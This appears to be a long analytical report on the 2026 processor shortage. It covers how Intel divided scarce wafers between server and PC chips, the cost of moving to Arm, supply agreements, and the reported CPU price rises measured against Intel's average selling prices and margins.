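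Switching away from Intel was easiest in Chromebooks. According to TrendForce, an executive at a distributor told CRN that shortages of Intel-based models were sending many customers to MediaTek. Chromebook users work mostly in a web browser, which Google already supplies for both Intel and MediaTek chips, so a school can often switch without its pupils noticing.

### What it costs to leave x86

Most other buyers have more to change. A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions for one type of processor, and an Arm chip cannot run x86 instructions directly. A company that has the source code can compile it again for Arm, but it must also find Arm versions of every library the program uses, rewrite any code tuned by hand for x86 and test the result. Some faults appear only at this stage. For example, Arm chips can reorder memory operations more freely than x86 chips, which can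 expose errors in programs that run on several cores at once.

Without the source code, the company depends on the software's supplier or on emulation, in which another program translates the x86 instructions as the software runs. Emulation slows software and does not work for everything. Windows on Arm, for instance, cannot emulate drivers, the programs that control printers and other hardware.

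The cost of converting software matters less to companies with many servers. Suppose Arm processors cut a computing bill by 20%. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on computing would save $20,000 a year, so it would take five years to recover a $100,000 conversion. A cloud company that spends $1 billion a year would save $200 million, and would recover a $50 million conversion in three months. This helps explain why the largest cloud companies adopted Arm first, and why Arm offered little to a small firm waiting for a few Xeons.

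Agents complicate the choice between x86 and Arm CPUs. The model can work with either kind beside the accelerators, but a coding agent has to run its user's software, and if that software exists only for x86, the agent's workspace needs an x86 CPU. Web searches and scripts in languages such as Python are usually easier to move to Arm.

### The same queue

Most of the new Arm-based processors come from TSMC, and many use its 3-nanometre process (N3), including Vera, the latest Graviton and Cobalt chips, Qualcomm's newest laptop processors and Apple's. When a cloud company installs one of these instead of a Xeon 6, it eases the shortage at Intel but adds to the demand for N3 wafers. Replacing a standard EPYC chip only moves the order from one busy TSMC process to another. The total silicon needed falls only if the Arm chip does the same work with less silicon.

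Arm-based chips could therefore help individual buyers but do little for the market as a whole. The clearest exception was again at the cheap end, because several of MediaTek's Chromebook chips are made on older processes, such as 6 nanometres, that AI accelerators no longer use.

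## How scarce processors were divided between servers and PCs

Intel could use its Intel 7 wafers for Raptor Lake PC chips or older Xeon server chips, and in 2026 it did not have enough for both. In January it told investors that, where possible, it was keeping its own wafers for data-centre products and using more wafers from outside manufacturers for PC chips. Only the PC business had an outside source, because TSMC already made many of Intel's PC chips, while Intel's own factories made the computing tiles of current Xeons. Operating profit at Intel's product divisions had already fallen by about $200 million in the last quarter of 2025, partly because outside manufacturers had made more of what they sold.

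### What a wafer earns

A chipmaker that is short of wafers needs to know how much each wafer earns, which can rank its products differently from the price of each chip. A common estimate of the number of chips on a wafer is

N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge, which waste more of the wafer when the chips are large.

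Intel's wafers are 300 millimetres across. The larger Raptor Lake desktop chips have an area of about 257 square millimetres, and each of the two tiles in a large fifth-generation Xeon has an area of about 763, according to published measurements. The formula gives 233 desktop chips per wafer, or 68 Xeon tiles, which is enough for 34 processors. The table multiplies the 233 desktop chips and the 34 Xeons by Intel's list prices at launch, assuming that every chip works and that buyers pay full price.

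| Processor, all on Intel 7 | Processors per wafer | List price at launch | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core i5-14600K, midrange desktop | 233 | $319 | $74,000 |
| Core i9-14900K, top desktop | 233 | $589 | $137,000 |
| Xeon Gold 6530, 32 cores | 34 | $2,128 | $72,000 |
| Xeon Platinum 8592+, 64 cores | 34 | $11,600 | $394,000 |

A wafer of the most expensive Xeon brings in nearly three times as much revenue as a wafer of the most expensive desktop chip. But the cheaper Xeon brings in no more per wafer than a midrange desktop chip, because it uses the same two large tiles with half the cores switched off. Intel therefore earns more per wafer by making expensive server chips instead of desktop chips, but not necessarily by making cheaper server chips. That may be one reason why smaller American firms waited so long for entry-level and midrange Xeons in the spring.

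Neither assumption holds in practice. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 77% of the desktop chips would be flawless but only 47% of the Xeon tiles. If Intel threw away every flawed piece, the top Xeon's lead would shrink from 2.9 times to 1.7 times, but it doesn't, because it can sell many of them as cheaper models with fewer cores. Cloud companies also negotiate large discounts, but the top Xeon would still match the top desktop chip at about $4,000, 65% below its list price.

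Most PC chips sell for far less than a Core i9. If a laptop maker pays $150 for a chip the same size, a wafer of them brings in about $35,000. Chips for the cheapest laptops are smaller, so more fit on a wafer, but they also sell for less. Intel therefore gives up the least revenue by making fewer of its cheapest PC chips.

AMD has a similar incentive, and its server and desktop prices are easier to compare because standard EPYC and desktop Ryzen processors use the same computing tile. The 128-core EPYC 9755 has 16 of these tiles and launched at $12,984, or about $810 per tile. The Ryzen 9 9950X has two and launched at $649, or about $325 per tile. These figures don't account for the cost of the other silicon in the package, which is much higher for EPYC.

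### Intel's results, quarter by quarter

If Intel acted on this incentive, its data-centre sales should have grown at the expense of its PC sales. The table covers its two product divisions, with changes from the previous quarter in brackets. Most figures come from Intel, but the third-quarter margins and quarterly changes come from *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026), an article on the technology site ZDNet Korea.

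| Quarter | Client revenue | Client operating margin | Data-centre revenue | Data-centre operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $8.2 billion (−4%) | 27% for both together | $4.7 billion (+15%) | 27% for both together |
| Q1 2026 | $7.7 billion (−6%) | 33% | $5.1 billion (+7%) | 31% |
| Q2 2026 | $8.9 billion (+15%) | 26% | $6.3 billion (+24%) | 40% |
| Q3 2026 | $8.1 billion (−9%) | 28% | $7.3 billion (+17%) | 42% |

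Blackwood reported that third-quarter data-centre revenue rose 78% from a year earlier, while client revenue fell 5%. The pattern in earlier quarters was more complicated than the direct shift from PCs to servers that these figures suggest.

The first two rows are consistent with a shift in supply from PCs to servers. Client revenue fell while data-centre revenue rose, and Intel had told investors in January to expect a weaker first quarter in PCs because it was giving servers priority. The second quarter does not fit this explanation, because client revenue grew by 15% in three months and, according to Intel, was 13% higher than a year earlier, even though PC makers were complaining most about shortages at that time. Intel's total output was rising by then, so it could sell more processors for both PCs and servers and still not meet demand for either.

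By the third quarter, PC demand was falling as well. Intel expected worldwide PC shipments in the second half to fall more than 20% from a year earlier, according to 권. A 5% fall in client revenue is small by comparison, even allowing for higher prices, and weak demand explains it better than a lack of wafers.

Intel's mix of chip sales is a clearer sign that it moved older capacity to servers. Processors on 18A rose from under 5% of client CPU revenue in the first quarter to about a third in the third quarter. If those shares are applied to the whole division's revenue, sales of everything else fell by roughly a quarter, from at least $7.3 billion to about $5.4 billion. Some of that fall came from Intel 7 capacity going to Xeons, and some from PC makers choosing newer chips or ordering less. The figure also includes chips that TSMC makes. Intel's accounts do not separate these causes.

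Data-centre revenue also rose by 43% between the first and third quarters, while output on Intel 3, the main process for Xeon 6, rose by around 15%. Older Xeons, higher prices and larger models accounted for part of the difference, but custom chips added only a little. They were bringing in just over $1 billion a year at the end of 2025, and the growth rates Intel reported afterwards imply that they contributed roughly $0.3 billion of the $2.6 billion rise in the division's quarterly revenue by the third quarter.

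### Why similar profit margins did not remove the incentive

Intel's client and data-centre divisions were about equally profitable in the first quarter. The client division, which sells PC chips, earned 33 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales, and the data-centre division earned 31. In total, the client division earned $1 billion more. These figures count against the idea that Intel diverted supply from a less profitable business to a more profitable one.

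Operating margin measures profit per dollar of sales, but Intel was short of wafers. Suppose a wafer brings in $100,000 as PC chips and $200,000 as server chips, and both businesses have operating margins of 32%. The wafer then earns $32,000 in PCs and $64,000 in servers. Even with equal margins, Intel therefore has an incentive to favor the business with more revenue per wafer. That revenue depends on the mix of models and the discounts that Intel keeps secret.

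Two unusual factors also raised the client division's first-quarter margin. According to Intel, the division had sold stock that it had already written down in its accounts, so most of the money from those sales counted as profit. Intel's manufacturing division was carrying most of the start-up costs of 18A, which was then used only for PC chips.

A division's margin also reflects costs such as chip design, which don't change when Intel makes one more wafer, so the change in profit as sales grow is a better guide to how to use the next wafer. Data-centre revenue rose by $1.2 billion in the second quarter and operating profit by about $1 billion. In the third quarter revenue rose by another $1 billion and profit by $0.6 billion. Very few businesses keep 60 to 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, though some of the increase came from higher prices, which add profit without using more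 wafers.

Client revenue also rose by $1.2 billion in the second quarter, but the division's profit fell by $173 million. Intel blamed inventory charges that it took while matching its factories to overall demand for PC and server chips. These charges make the second-quarter gap between the divisions look too wide, while the sale of old stock had made the first-quarter gap look too narrow. In the third quarter the data-centre margin was still 14 points higher than the client margin. When Intel decided in January to favour servers, its margins did not clearly justify the choice, but later results supported it.

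Dividing processors between servers and PCs also became easier because Intel expected client sales to fall by 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, according to Martin, and data-centre sales to rise by around 15%. The data-centre division would then be larger, with sales of about $8.4 billion against $6.5 billion for the client division. Weak PC sales free Intel 7 wafers for older Xeons, but they don't increase the supply of Intel 3 wafers or of the substrates that Xeon 6 needs.

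### Which buyers went short

Guzzi, Intel's head of reseller relations, said in March that the shortage affected everyone and did not come from giving one customer priority, according to TrendForce. In the same report, an Intel spokesperson said that the company was giving priority to high-performance CPUs but remained "committed to the entry-level PC". Both statements can be true, because Intel could rank its products without ranking its customers. But a firm that builds only school laptops is still at a disadvantage, because it buys only low-priority products.

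The shortage was clearest in Chromebooks, which use some of Intel's cheapest processors. Even the distributor that saw no other Intel shortages in March was short of these. Many Chromebook buyers could switch to models with MediaTek's Arm-based chips, but makers of cheap Windows laptops had fewer alternatives until Intel's Core Series 3 became available in quantity.

Unlike Chromebook makers, makers of industrial computers had almost no alternative to Intel. Because Intel holds about 90% of this market, by DIGITIMES's estimate, AMD has few suitable designs ready, and Intel can keep these buyers waiting without much risk of losing them.

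Intel had a reason not to neglect industrial PC makers for long. Sales for industrial and other equipment outside data centres made up roughly 10% of client revenue in the second quarter, or about $0.9 billion, and Intel expected this market to become at least as large as the PC market over time. In July it mentioned solid sales there, which is consistent with Nikkei's report in May that supply to industrial PC makers had improved.

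The evidence about small PC brands is thinner, and most of it comes from individual managers. But even a modest preference for large customers can leave small ones very short of processors. For example, if large PC makers order 800,000 processors and small ones order 200,000, but Intel has only 800,000 to sell, equal cuts would give each company 80% of its order. If Intel instead gave the large companies 90% of their orders, they would take 720,000 processors and leave 80,000 for the small ones, or 40% of what they ordered.

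### Why large manufacturers fared better

Even large manufacturers such as HP and Dell were receiving fewer processors than they needed in March. But they plan their purchases with Intel well in advance, buy across its range and can accept a different model when one runs out. Dell also sells both PCs and servers, so Intel would risk losing business in both if it left Dell short of processors.

A senior executive at an American systems integrator, which assembles and installs computer systems for other businesses, gave CRN a supporting account. According to Martin, the executive said in October that he had not seen the kind of shortage Intel was reporting. He suspected that manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro had secured suitable allocations for customers like his. He said their orders were closer to what buyers had forecast, whereas the largest cloud companies would say "I'll take everything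 you have".

His evidence is limited because he spoke anonymously about one company's business in the United States and was guessing at how Dell and Supermicro had obtained their chips. He also spoke in October, long after the worst reports. But he had little to gain from denying a shortage that was hurting him, and his explanation fits what other small American firms said. NCS Technologies, which builds its own servers, faced long waits for Xeons in March, while a company that gets its servers through Dell can benefit from Dell's allocation.

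He also said that his customers were not yet building data centres for agents, which he associated with one CPU for every GPU. His comments affect how to interpret Intel's claim that demand far exceeded supply, because a cloud company that will take every processor on offer adds a great deal to unmet demand even if its existing services keep running. An ordinary business waiting for ten servers may have to postpone a project, though its order barely changes the total. Intel's figures for lost sales therefore give little indication of how many customers were waiting for small orders like this.

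The companies that build servers for the brands and cloud firms were less comfortable. Lee (2026) reports in *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* that Inventec, a large Taiwanese maker of server motherboards, said in July that supply gaps would widen from the third quarter and could reduce its shipments. A source in the supply chain added that some companies did not want to discuss their shortages for fear that suppliers would send the parts elsewhere.

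That fear makes sense if suppliers favour customers who can use a chip immediately. A server maker with no memory cannot finish its servers, so Intel may prefer to send the processors to a competitor that has memory. Companies in this position have a reason to hide a shortage, while others, such as the anonymous sources in April, have a reason to exaggerate one, so public complaints do not reliably show who was worst off.

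### Why waiting did not guarantee a delivery

A quoted lead time holds only if the supplier fills orders roughly in sequence. When the supplier allocates chips, it may fill a later order before an earlier one. Suppose 50,000 chips are on order and Intel delivers 10,000 a week. The last customer in line should wait five weeks. If preferred customers then order another 8,000 chips a week and Intel serves them first, only 2,000 a week are left for the original queue, and the wait becomes 25 weeks. If the new orders reach 10,000 a week, customers in the original queue receive no chips.

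Raptor Lake buyers faced a further risk because analysts expected Intel to discontinue the line during 2026. A chipmaker normally gives notice and accepts final orders before it stops making a product, but a buyer with a distant delivery date still depends on Intel allocating enough wafers to the line until then. The DIGITIMES source may have been referring to this risk when saying that lead times had become meaningless.

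Customers can easily cancel orders, so Intel also has good reason to doubt that all of them are real, and to favour customers whose past purchases or signed commitments make their orders more believable. A company that orders twice as many chips as it needs may therefore gain very little, particularly if it is small and Intel can look up its usual purchases.

### Redesigns around newer chips

PC makers responded by designing machines around processors that Intel was making in larger numbers. By the third quarter, sales of Intel's 18A chips had grown much faster than suggested by the April forecast, which predicted a move to Arrow Lake. Shipments of Core Series 3, the cheaper 18A line, rose by about 70% in one quarter, and Intel had reportedly sold all it could supply.

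Core Series 3 was therefore sold out in October while the overall PC market was shrinking. The earlier shortage had affected cheap PCs most, and demand for the chip meant to ease it still exceeded supply. Higher memory prices probably added to that demand, since PC makers paying more for memory look for cheaper processors to keep PC prices down.

Intel also seems to have steered some buyers towards its newest products. The PC company in Nikkei's May report, for example, received 18A chips in place of some older ones. One company's experience is not enough to establish a general policy, but such a policy would suit Intel because it would free Intel 7 wafers for Xeons and spread the cost of the new factories over more chips. Intel's 18A sales would have grown even without this pressure, so their growth is not evidence of how hard Intel pushed.

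### Long-term supply deals

Server customers sought firmer promises of supply. In January, Intel was already talking to important customers about their needs beyond 2026. Blackwood reported that by October Intel had a multiyear Xeon collaboration with Oracle's cloud business, as well as its agreements with Google and others. Oracle planned to use Diamond Rapids, the server processor due in 2027.

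On 23 July Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Chinese server customers were also signing longer purchase agreements with both Intel and AMD. The agreements typically fixed how many processors the customer would buy but left the price open, according to AsiaOne's version of the report, *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026). Most covered about a year, though one of the two people said the chipmakers had discussed two years or more with some customers. Neither company answered Reuters' request for comment.

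Most of Intel's other long-term agreements run for three to five years and set both volume and price. A Chinese customer whose deal sets only volume still bears the risk of rising prices. For example, if it commits to 10,000 processors a quarter at a starting price of $5,000, and the price rises by 10% each quarter, its bill grows from $50 million in the first quarter to about $67 million in the fourth. It accepts this risk because being unable to build a server may cost it more than paying a higher price for the processor.

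Chipmakers gain more than customers from such a deal, because they can plan their wafers around a known volume and still charge more if the shortage gets worse. Customers would benefit if prices fell, but that was unlikely to happen soon, as prices were still rising in July. It is also unclear how binding the volumes are, since Reuters gave no details of penalties for cancelling or failing to deliver.

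AsiaOne compared the deals to those in the memory market, where buyers had already accepted longer commitments. Firm commitments should reduce duplicate ordering, because customers have to take the chips they order. However, the deals make the shortage worse for buyers without an agreement. For example, if 90 processors are available for every 100 wanted, and customers with agreements want 60 and get them all, the other buyers get only 30 of the 40 they want.

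## How much prices rose, by each measure

Purchase agreements made processor deliveries more certain but did not prevent price increases. Estimates of the increase in 2026 range from 5% to over 40%. They cover different products and dates, and mix contract, list and average selling prices.

### The spring estimates

In early February, PC processors cost about the same as before. Several PC vendors in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's huge electronics market, told the Chinese news service Cailian Press that they had seen no clear increase, according to TrendForce's *CPU Prices Reportedly Diverge as Consumer Stays Flat* (2026). Sellers still had stock to clear, and competition made it hard for chipmakers to pass on higher costs. Some sellers had switched from CPUs to memory, which earned them much more. But industry sources told Cailian Press that Intel and AMD had sold most of their server CPU capacity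 for 2026 and planned to raise server CPU prices by 10–15%.

PC processor prices followed in late March. Intel told its partners on 19 March that most PC processors would cost about 10% more from the end of the month, according to HWCooling's summary of a report by Korea's ET News. Yang reported that Intel's David Feng confirmed higher quotes for OEMs but didn't give a percentage. Intel then changed its server prices on 1 April, according to the Commercial Times article that TrendForce relayed.

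| Published | Estimated rise | Processors | Compared with | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | About 10% | Most Intel PC chips | Prices before the end of March | PC industry sources, to ET News |
| Late March | Up to 15% | AMD PC chips | A year earlier | Nikkei Asia |
| Late March | 10–15% on average | Intel and AMD | Unclear | Nikkei Asia |
| 17 April | 10–15% | Intel and AMD | "Recently" | DIGITIMES |
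| 22 April | 5–10% | Consumer chips | March | ODMs, to Commercial Times |
| 22 April | 10–20% | Server chips | March | ODMs, to Commercial Times |

The 10–15% estimates fit the ODMs' figures if the estimates cover PC and server chips together. In the first quarter, Intel's client division brought in about 60% of the company's product revenue and the data-centre division 40%. With those weights, the ODMs' two ranges give an average rise of 7–14%.

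But Nikkei and DIGITIMES spoke mostly to companies that make PCs. If their 10–15% refers to PC chips alone, it overlaps with the ODMs' 5–10% only at 10%. Part of the gap may come from different starting dates. AMD's "up to 15%" covers a year, so it could combine a 5% rise in 2025 with a rise of about 9.5% in the spring (1.05 × 1.095 ≈ 1.15).

The choice of products could explain the rest. TrendForce had found increases of more than 15% on some entry-level and older notebook chips. If those chips rose by 15% and all others by 5%, a PC maker that spends a quarter of its processor budget on them would pay 7.5% more for its processors overall, while one that spends three-quarters would pay 12.5% more.

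Price increases also reach buyers at different times. In April, a large ODM may still have been receiving chips it had ordered at the old price, while a small company buying from a distributor paid the new price immediately. None of the sources published enough detail to separate these effects, but together they could easily account for a gap of five percentage points.

### Intel's new list prices in July

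The spring increases were mostly changes to private contracts. In early July, Intel also raised some of its published prices. Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* that some Xeon chips now cost over $1,000 more, and that Intel had confirmed the increases and attributed them to supply costs and demand. The Russian site CNews put the rise for the most expensive server chip at about $1,500 (*Intel взвинчивает цены на процессоры для ПК и серверов*, 2026, "Intel jacks up prices of PC and server processors").

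On the consumer side, the recommended price of the Core Ultra 200S Plus desktop chips rose by $30 to $50, according to Ubergizmo's *Intel Quietly Raises Core Ultra Plus CPU Prices; Prepare Your Pockets!* (2026). For a processor that costs $200 to $300, that is an increase of 10–25%. Intel launched the line in March at prices that HWCooling called surprisingly low, and the site wondered whether Intel had set them with the coming increase in mind.

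*英特尔确认，CPU涨价！* (2026) ("Intel confirms CPU price rise"), in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reported that some fifth-generation Xeon server chips now had higher list prices than at their 2023 launch, by more than $1,300 in the most extreme case. For comparison, $1,300 is about 11% of the $11,600 launch price of the top 64-core model. Such a rise is unusual two and a half years after launch, when newer models have normally pushed a chip's price down.

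List prices for high-end Xeon 6 chips were still below their 2024 launch level, because Intel had cut them in 2025, but some models cost twice as much as they had at retail in mid-2025. Those models must have sold for less than half their launch price in mid-2025, so Intel was largely reversing an earlier discount. The doubling therefore exaggerates how far their prices had moved from their usual level.

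Intel did not raise the price of every chip. National Business Daily reported that the list prices of some entry-level Arrow Lake processors were slightly below their launch prices. The newspaper also quoted a statement of 6 July in which Intel attributed the changes to market conditions and its regular monitoring of supply chain costs.

Reports also put the rise in server processor prices in China at over 40%. Two increases of 20% would produce that (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), and so would losing a 30% discount off the list price (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Chinese buyers who had neither a long-term agreement nor a large order to offer could plausibly have faced a rise of about this size. However, Intel's accounts rule out an increase that large for its average server customer in the first half of the year.

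### Reports of further rises in the autumn

On 8 September, DIGITIMES cited supply chain sources as saying that Intel would raise prices by another 10%. It would be the third increase of the year, after those in the first quarter and in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly set to hike CPU prices by 10%*. The sources did not identify the products. TechSpot's *Intel's CPUs could get 10% more expensive next month* (2026) gave October as the likely date.

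Three increases of 10% would compound to 33%, but few processors can have had all three. The spring increase covered most PC chips, while the July increase covered selected desktop and server models.

The reports about AMD are weaker. A post on the Asian forum Board Channels claimed that TSMC had told its customers to expect a 10% price rise, and that AMD had in turn announced a 10% "price adjustment" for all its chips. A leaker drew attention to the post, the site Wccftech noticed it, and TechRadar's *AMD GPUs and CPUs could be the next victims* repeated the rumour, giving the fourth quarter as the expected date.

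In October, Gizchina's *PC Processors Are Getting More Expensive* (2026) reported that Intel's PC chip prices had risen by around 10% since September, and those of certain Panther Lake models by 15–20%. It also reported that Qualcomm had raised prices by 10% and that AMD was preparing to do the same. The article deserves little weight because it links to a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, calls Panther Lake "upcoming" nine months after its launch, and gives Intel's increase as 15–20% in its summary table without limiting that figure to certain models.

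| Date, 2026 | Processors | Change | Kind of price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | PC chips in Shenzhen | None | Market | Reported |
| Late March | Intel PC chips | About 10% | Contract | Intel confirmed a rise, but not its size |
| Late March to early April | AMD PC chips | Up to 15% in a year | Contract | Reported |
| 1 April | Intel server chips | Probably within the ODMs' 10–20% | Contract | Reported |
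| Early July | Intel Core Ultra 200S Plus | $30–50 | List | Confirmed |
| Early July | Selected Intel Xeon chips | Over $1,000 for some | List | Confirmed |
| Mid-2026 | Server chips in China | Over 40% | Unclear | Reported |
| September or October | Intel, products not named | About 10% | Probably contract | Reported |
| September | Some Intel Panther Lake chips | 15–20% | Probably contract | Reported, weak source |
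| October | Qualcomm laptop chips | 10% | Probably contract | Reported, weak source |
| Fourth quarter | All AMD chips | About 10% | Probably contract | Rumour |
| 2027 | CPUs in general | Further rises, no figure | Unclear | Forecast by institutional investors |

July's list prices are the last entry that Intel confirmed, so the direction of prices between then and early December depends on unnamed sources.

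The forecast for 2027 is also vaguer than some headlines suggest. The investors Commercial Times cited in April expected prices to keep rising as long as AI companies kept building data centres and manufacturing remained a bottleneck, but they gave no percentage. According to the Tom's Hardware article, AMD's new products are due between June and July, after Intel's in March. The article's headline says that AMD "will follow up between June and July", which could be mistaken for a forecast of an AMD price rise in 2027.

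### Separating price from product mix

Intel reported much larger increases to the American securities regulator. It said its average selling price (ASP) in the second quarter was 27% higher than a year earlier for PC chips and 48% higher for server chips. But an ASP can rise sharply even if the price of each chip stays the same.

A chipmaker's average selling price can rise even if the price of each chip stays the same. A company that sells 60 chips at $100 and 40 at $300 has an average price of $180. If a shortage changes its sales to 40 of the cheaper chips and 50 of the more expensive ones, the average rises 17% to $211, on 10% fewer chips. A PC maker that wanted the $100 chips but had to buy the $300 ones still pays $200 more for each one.

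Intel's PC business went through something similar. The table compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025.

| | PC chips | Server chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price | +27% | +48% |
| Units sold | −8% | +9% |
| Revenue from these chips (price × units) | +17% | +61% |
| Revenue of the whole division | +13% | +59% |

The average selling price of notebook and desktop chips rose 27% and unit sales fell 8%, so revenue from them rose about 17% (1.27 × 0.92 ≈ 1.17), or by $1.1 billion to $7.7 billion. The client division's total revenue rose only 12.8%, from $7.87 billion to $8.88 billion, because revenue from its other products, such as chips for industrial equipment, fell by $127 million to $1.1 billion. Reports on the quarter often combined the price and unit figures with the division's revenue growth, which covers more products.

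Intel attributed the rise in both average selling prices mostly to customers buying more expensive models and "to a lesser extent" to price increases. If less than half of each rise came from price increases, PC chips became at most about 13% more expensive in a year, and server chips at most about 24%. Some buyers in China may have paid over 40% more, but an increase that large cannot have been typical for Intel's server customers by June.

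According to the same filing, the ASP rose by 22% for PC chips and 38% for server chips over the first six months of 2026, while PC chip units fell by 10% and server chip units rose by 2%. If average prices were about the same in both of the 2025 quarters used for comparison, the ASP was already up by around 15% for PC chips and 26% for server chips in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter ended on 28 March, before most of the reported price increases could have had much effect, so product mix probably explains most of those gains.

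The increase then went from 15% to 27% for PC chips and from 26% to 48% for server chips, a further rise of about 10% for PCs (1.27 ÷ 1.15) and 17% for servers (1.48 ÷ 1.26) from one quarter to the next. These figures also reflect customers' continued move to more expensive models, so the spring price increases themselves were probably smaller. The ODMs' ranges of 5–10% and 10–20% therefore look about right for Intel, and 10–15% looks slightly high as an average for its PC chips.

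AMD does not publish enough data for the same calculation. It reported a double-digit rise in its average server price, but that figure also reflects both price changes and changes in the mix of products sold.

### Rising costs or scarcity?

The chipmakers and their suppliers gave two reasons for the increases. DIGITIMES reported in April that both companies had raised prices to reflect higher costs. Feng mentioned supply and demand. Intel cited both in its filing, describing "demand-based pricing actions" that were partly meant to offset higher input costs.

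Some costs did go up. Substrates were scarce, and Intel has little control over the price of the wafers in many Core Ultra chips because TSMC sets it. The war with Iran that began on 28 February raised energy prices, and Iranian strikes on two gas fields in Qatar caused a worldwide shortage of helium, which chip factories need. Memory prices matter less because most processors are sold without memory chips, so expensive memory mainly affects the company that builds the computer.

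By July, according to Intel, the main Panther Lake model cost about half as much to make as it had in January. Wafers on Intel 3 and Intel 4 had also become cheaper. So if the reported price increase of 15–20% on some Panther Lake models is real, higher manufacturing costs, the reason Gizchina gave, are a poor explanation for it.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods sold, is one way to test the two explanations. A chip that costs $60 to make and sells for $100 has a gross margin of 40%. If the cost rises by $6 and the company adds $6 to the price, the margin falls to 37.7%. If the company instead raises the price by 10%, the same percentage as the cost, the margin stays at 40%. If the price rises by 10% and the cost does not change, the margin rises to 45.5%. Price increases that only cover costs should therefore leave the margin flat or slightly lower.

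| Quarter | Intel's forecast | Actual gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | – | 38.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | 39.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | – | 43.0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 37.1% | – |

These figures follow standard US accounting rules. The first-quarter figure comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals in Intel's filing. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) also shows that the margin rose by almost five percentage points in the year to the third quarter, which means Intel was doing more than recovering its costs.

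Scarcity may not account for all of that gain. Better yields, fuller factories and sales of more profitable models also raise the margin. Zinsner credited the unexpectedly good second quarter to higher revenue, better yields and higher average selling prices, but didn't say how much each had added.

In the second quarter, Intel's cost of sales was $9.6 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion, a margin of 40.4%. Without an average price increase of 5%, the same chips would have brought in about $15.4 billion, and the margin would have been 37.4%. The reported increases should therefore have added three points or more to the margin, but it was only one point higher than in the first quarter.

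Much of the difference comes from the client division's inventory write-down. It was the main reason the division's charges were $669 million higher than a year earlier, an increase equal to about four points of Intel's margin. The first quarter had also benefited from sales of old stock. Without these effects, the improvement in the spring would have been much larger.

Intel had not expected this. In April it forecast that its margin would fall to 37.5% in the second quarter, according to its results release, even though its spring price increases were already in effect. It evidently expected the cost of starting up 18A to outweigh them. A chipmaker exploiting a shortage without restraint would be unlikely to expect its margin to shrink, so the forecast is some evidence that Intel really was concerned about its costs.

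The evidence of scarcity is strongest in servers. The data-centre division's operating margin rose from 16% in the second quarter of 2025 to 40% a year later. Its revenue grew by $2.3 billion and the profit on the products it sold grew by $1.7 billion, so higher costs used up only about a quarter of the extra revenue. Selling a larger share of expensive chips contributed to the higher margin, but customers with a real alternative would have resisted paying so much more.

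The evidence for PC chips is more mixed. Revenue rose by $1.1 billion and the client division's product profit by $0.7 billion, so higher costs took up more than a third of the added revenue. The division's operating margin was 26% in both years. It would have been higher without the write-down, but there was no jump like the one in servers.

AMD's accounts cast doubt on the claim that higher costs explain the rumoured autumn price increase. AMD's products cost it $5.1 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $11.5 billion. Even if all of that had gone to TSMC, a 10% rise in TSMC's prices would have cost AMD $0.51 billion, or 4.4% of its revenue. A 10% increase on all AMD chips would bring in more than twice as much. Even to keep its gross margin unchanged, AMD would need an increase of less than 10%, because packaging, substrates and other items make up part of its costs.

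Demand was falling, so scarcity is not a convincing reason for raising PC chip prices in the autumn either. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel expected the slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027. TechSpot's summary of the DIGITIMES report gives a different motive for the increase, saying Intel was putting profit margins first while Tan reviewed prices, manufacturing costs and the product range. A company whose unit sales are shrinking may try to earn more from each chip, but PC makers with excess stock can more easily refuse to pay higher prices.

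Intel's fourth-quarter forecast gives no sign that a broad 10% price increase was about to lift its profits. Blackwood reported that the company expected its gross margin to drop by almost six points, to 37.1%, on revenue of about $15.5 billion. Lower PC sales spread the factories' fixed costs over fewer chips, and the shutdown at Kiryat Gat made this worse. The autumn increase may still have happened, but if so it was too small, too narrow or too late to offset these problems.

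### How the April forecasts turned out

In April, TrendForce reported a market expectation that Intel would raise prices another 8–10% in the second half of the year. On top of a 10% rise in the spring, that would make processors 19–21% more expensive than at the beginning of March (1.10 × 1.08 ≈ 1.19 and 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.21).

Prices rose, as forecast. Intel raised list prices in July, and the 10% increase reported in September matches the upper end of the forecast. The total of 19–21% is less certain, because the July changes varied widely between models and Intel has not confirmed the later increase. For PC chips, that total would also require PC makers to have accepted higher prices in a falling market.

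Intel's July price list also confirms the new round of increases predicted for the third quarter, at least for Intel. Commercial Times also expected the spring increases to help Intel's gross margin recover in the second quarter, and this prediction was more accurate than Intel's own forecast.

Commercial Times expected AMD to raise server prices once in the second quarter and once in the third, by 16–17% in total, but this remains unproven. Two equal increases would be about 8% each, less than the 10–20% that ODMs reported for server chips in the spring. AMD's average server price did rise in the second quarter, but the company never confirmed either increase. The rumour in September was about a separate increase across its whole range.

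In April, notebook suppliers told DIGITIMES that they expected no further increases in the near future. They were right for at least two and a half months, and possibly longer, because the PC chips on Intel's July list were desktop models. The next reported increase that probably affected notebooks came in September. By then, many PC makers were more worried about selling their machines than about finding processors.

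## Was the processor shortage worse than the memory shortage?

In April 2026, DIGITIMES' sources said the processor shortage was worse than the memory shortage. They were comparing how easily they could get the two parts, not how much the parts cost. Their claim is therefore compatible with PC makers struggling to sell their machines that autumn mainly because memory had become so expensive. In terms of availability, which shortage was worse depends on the buyer and the month.

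### Higher prices or unfilled orders

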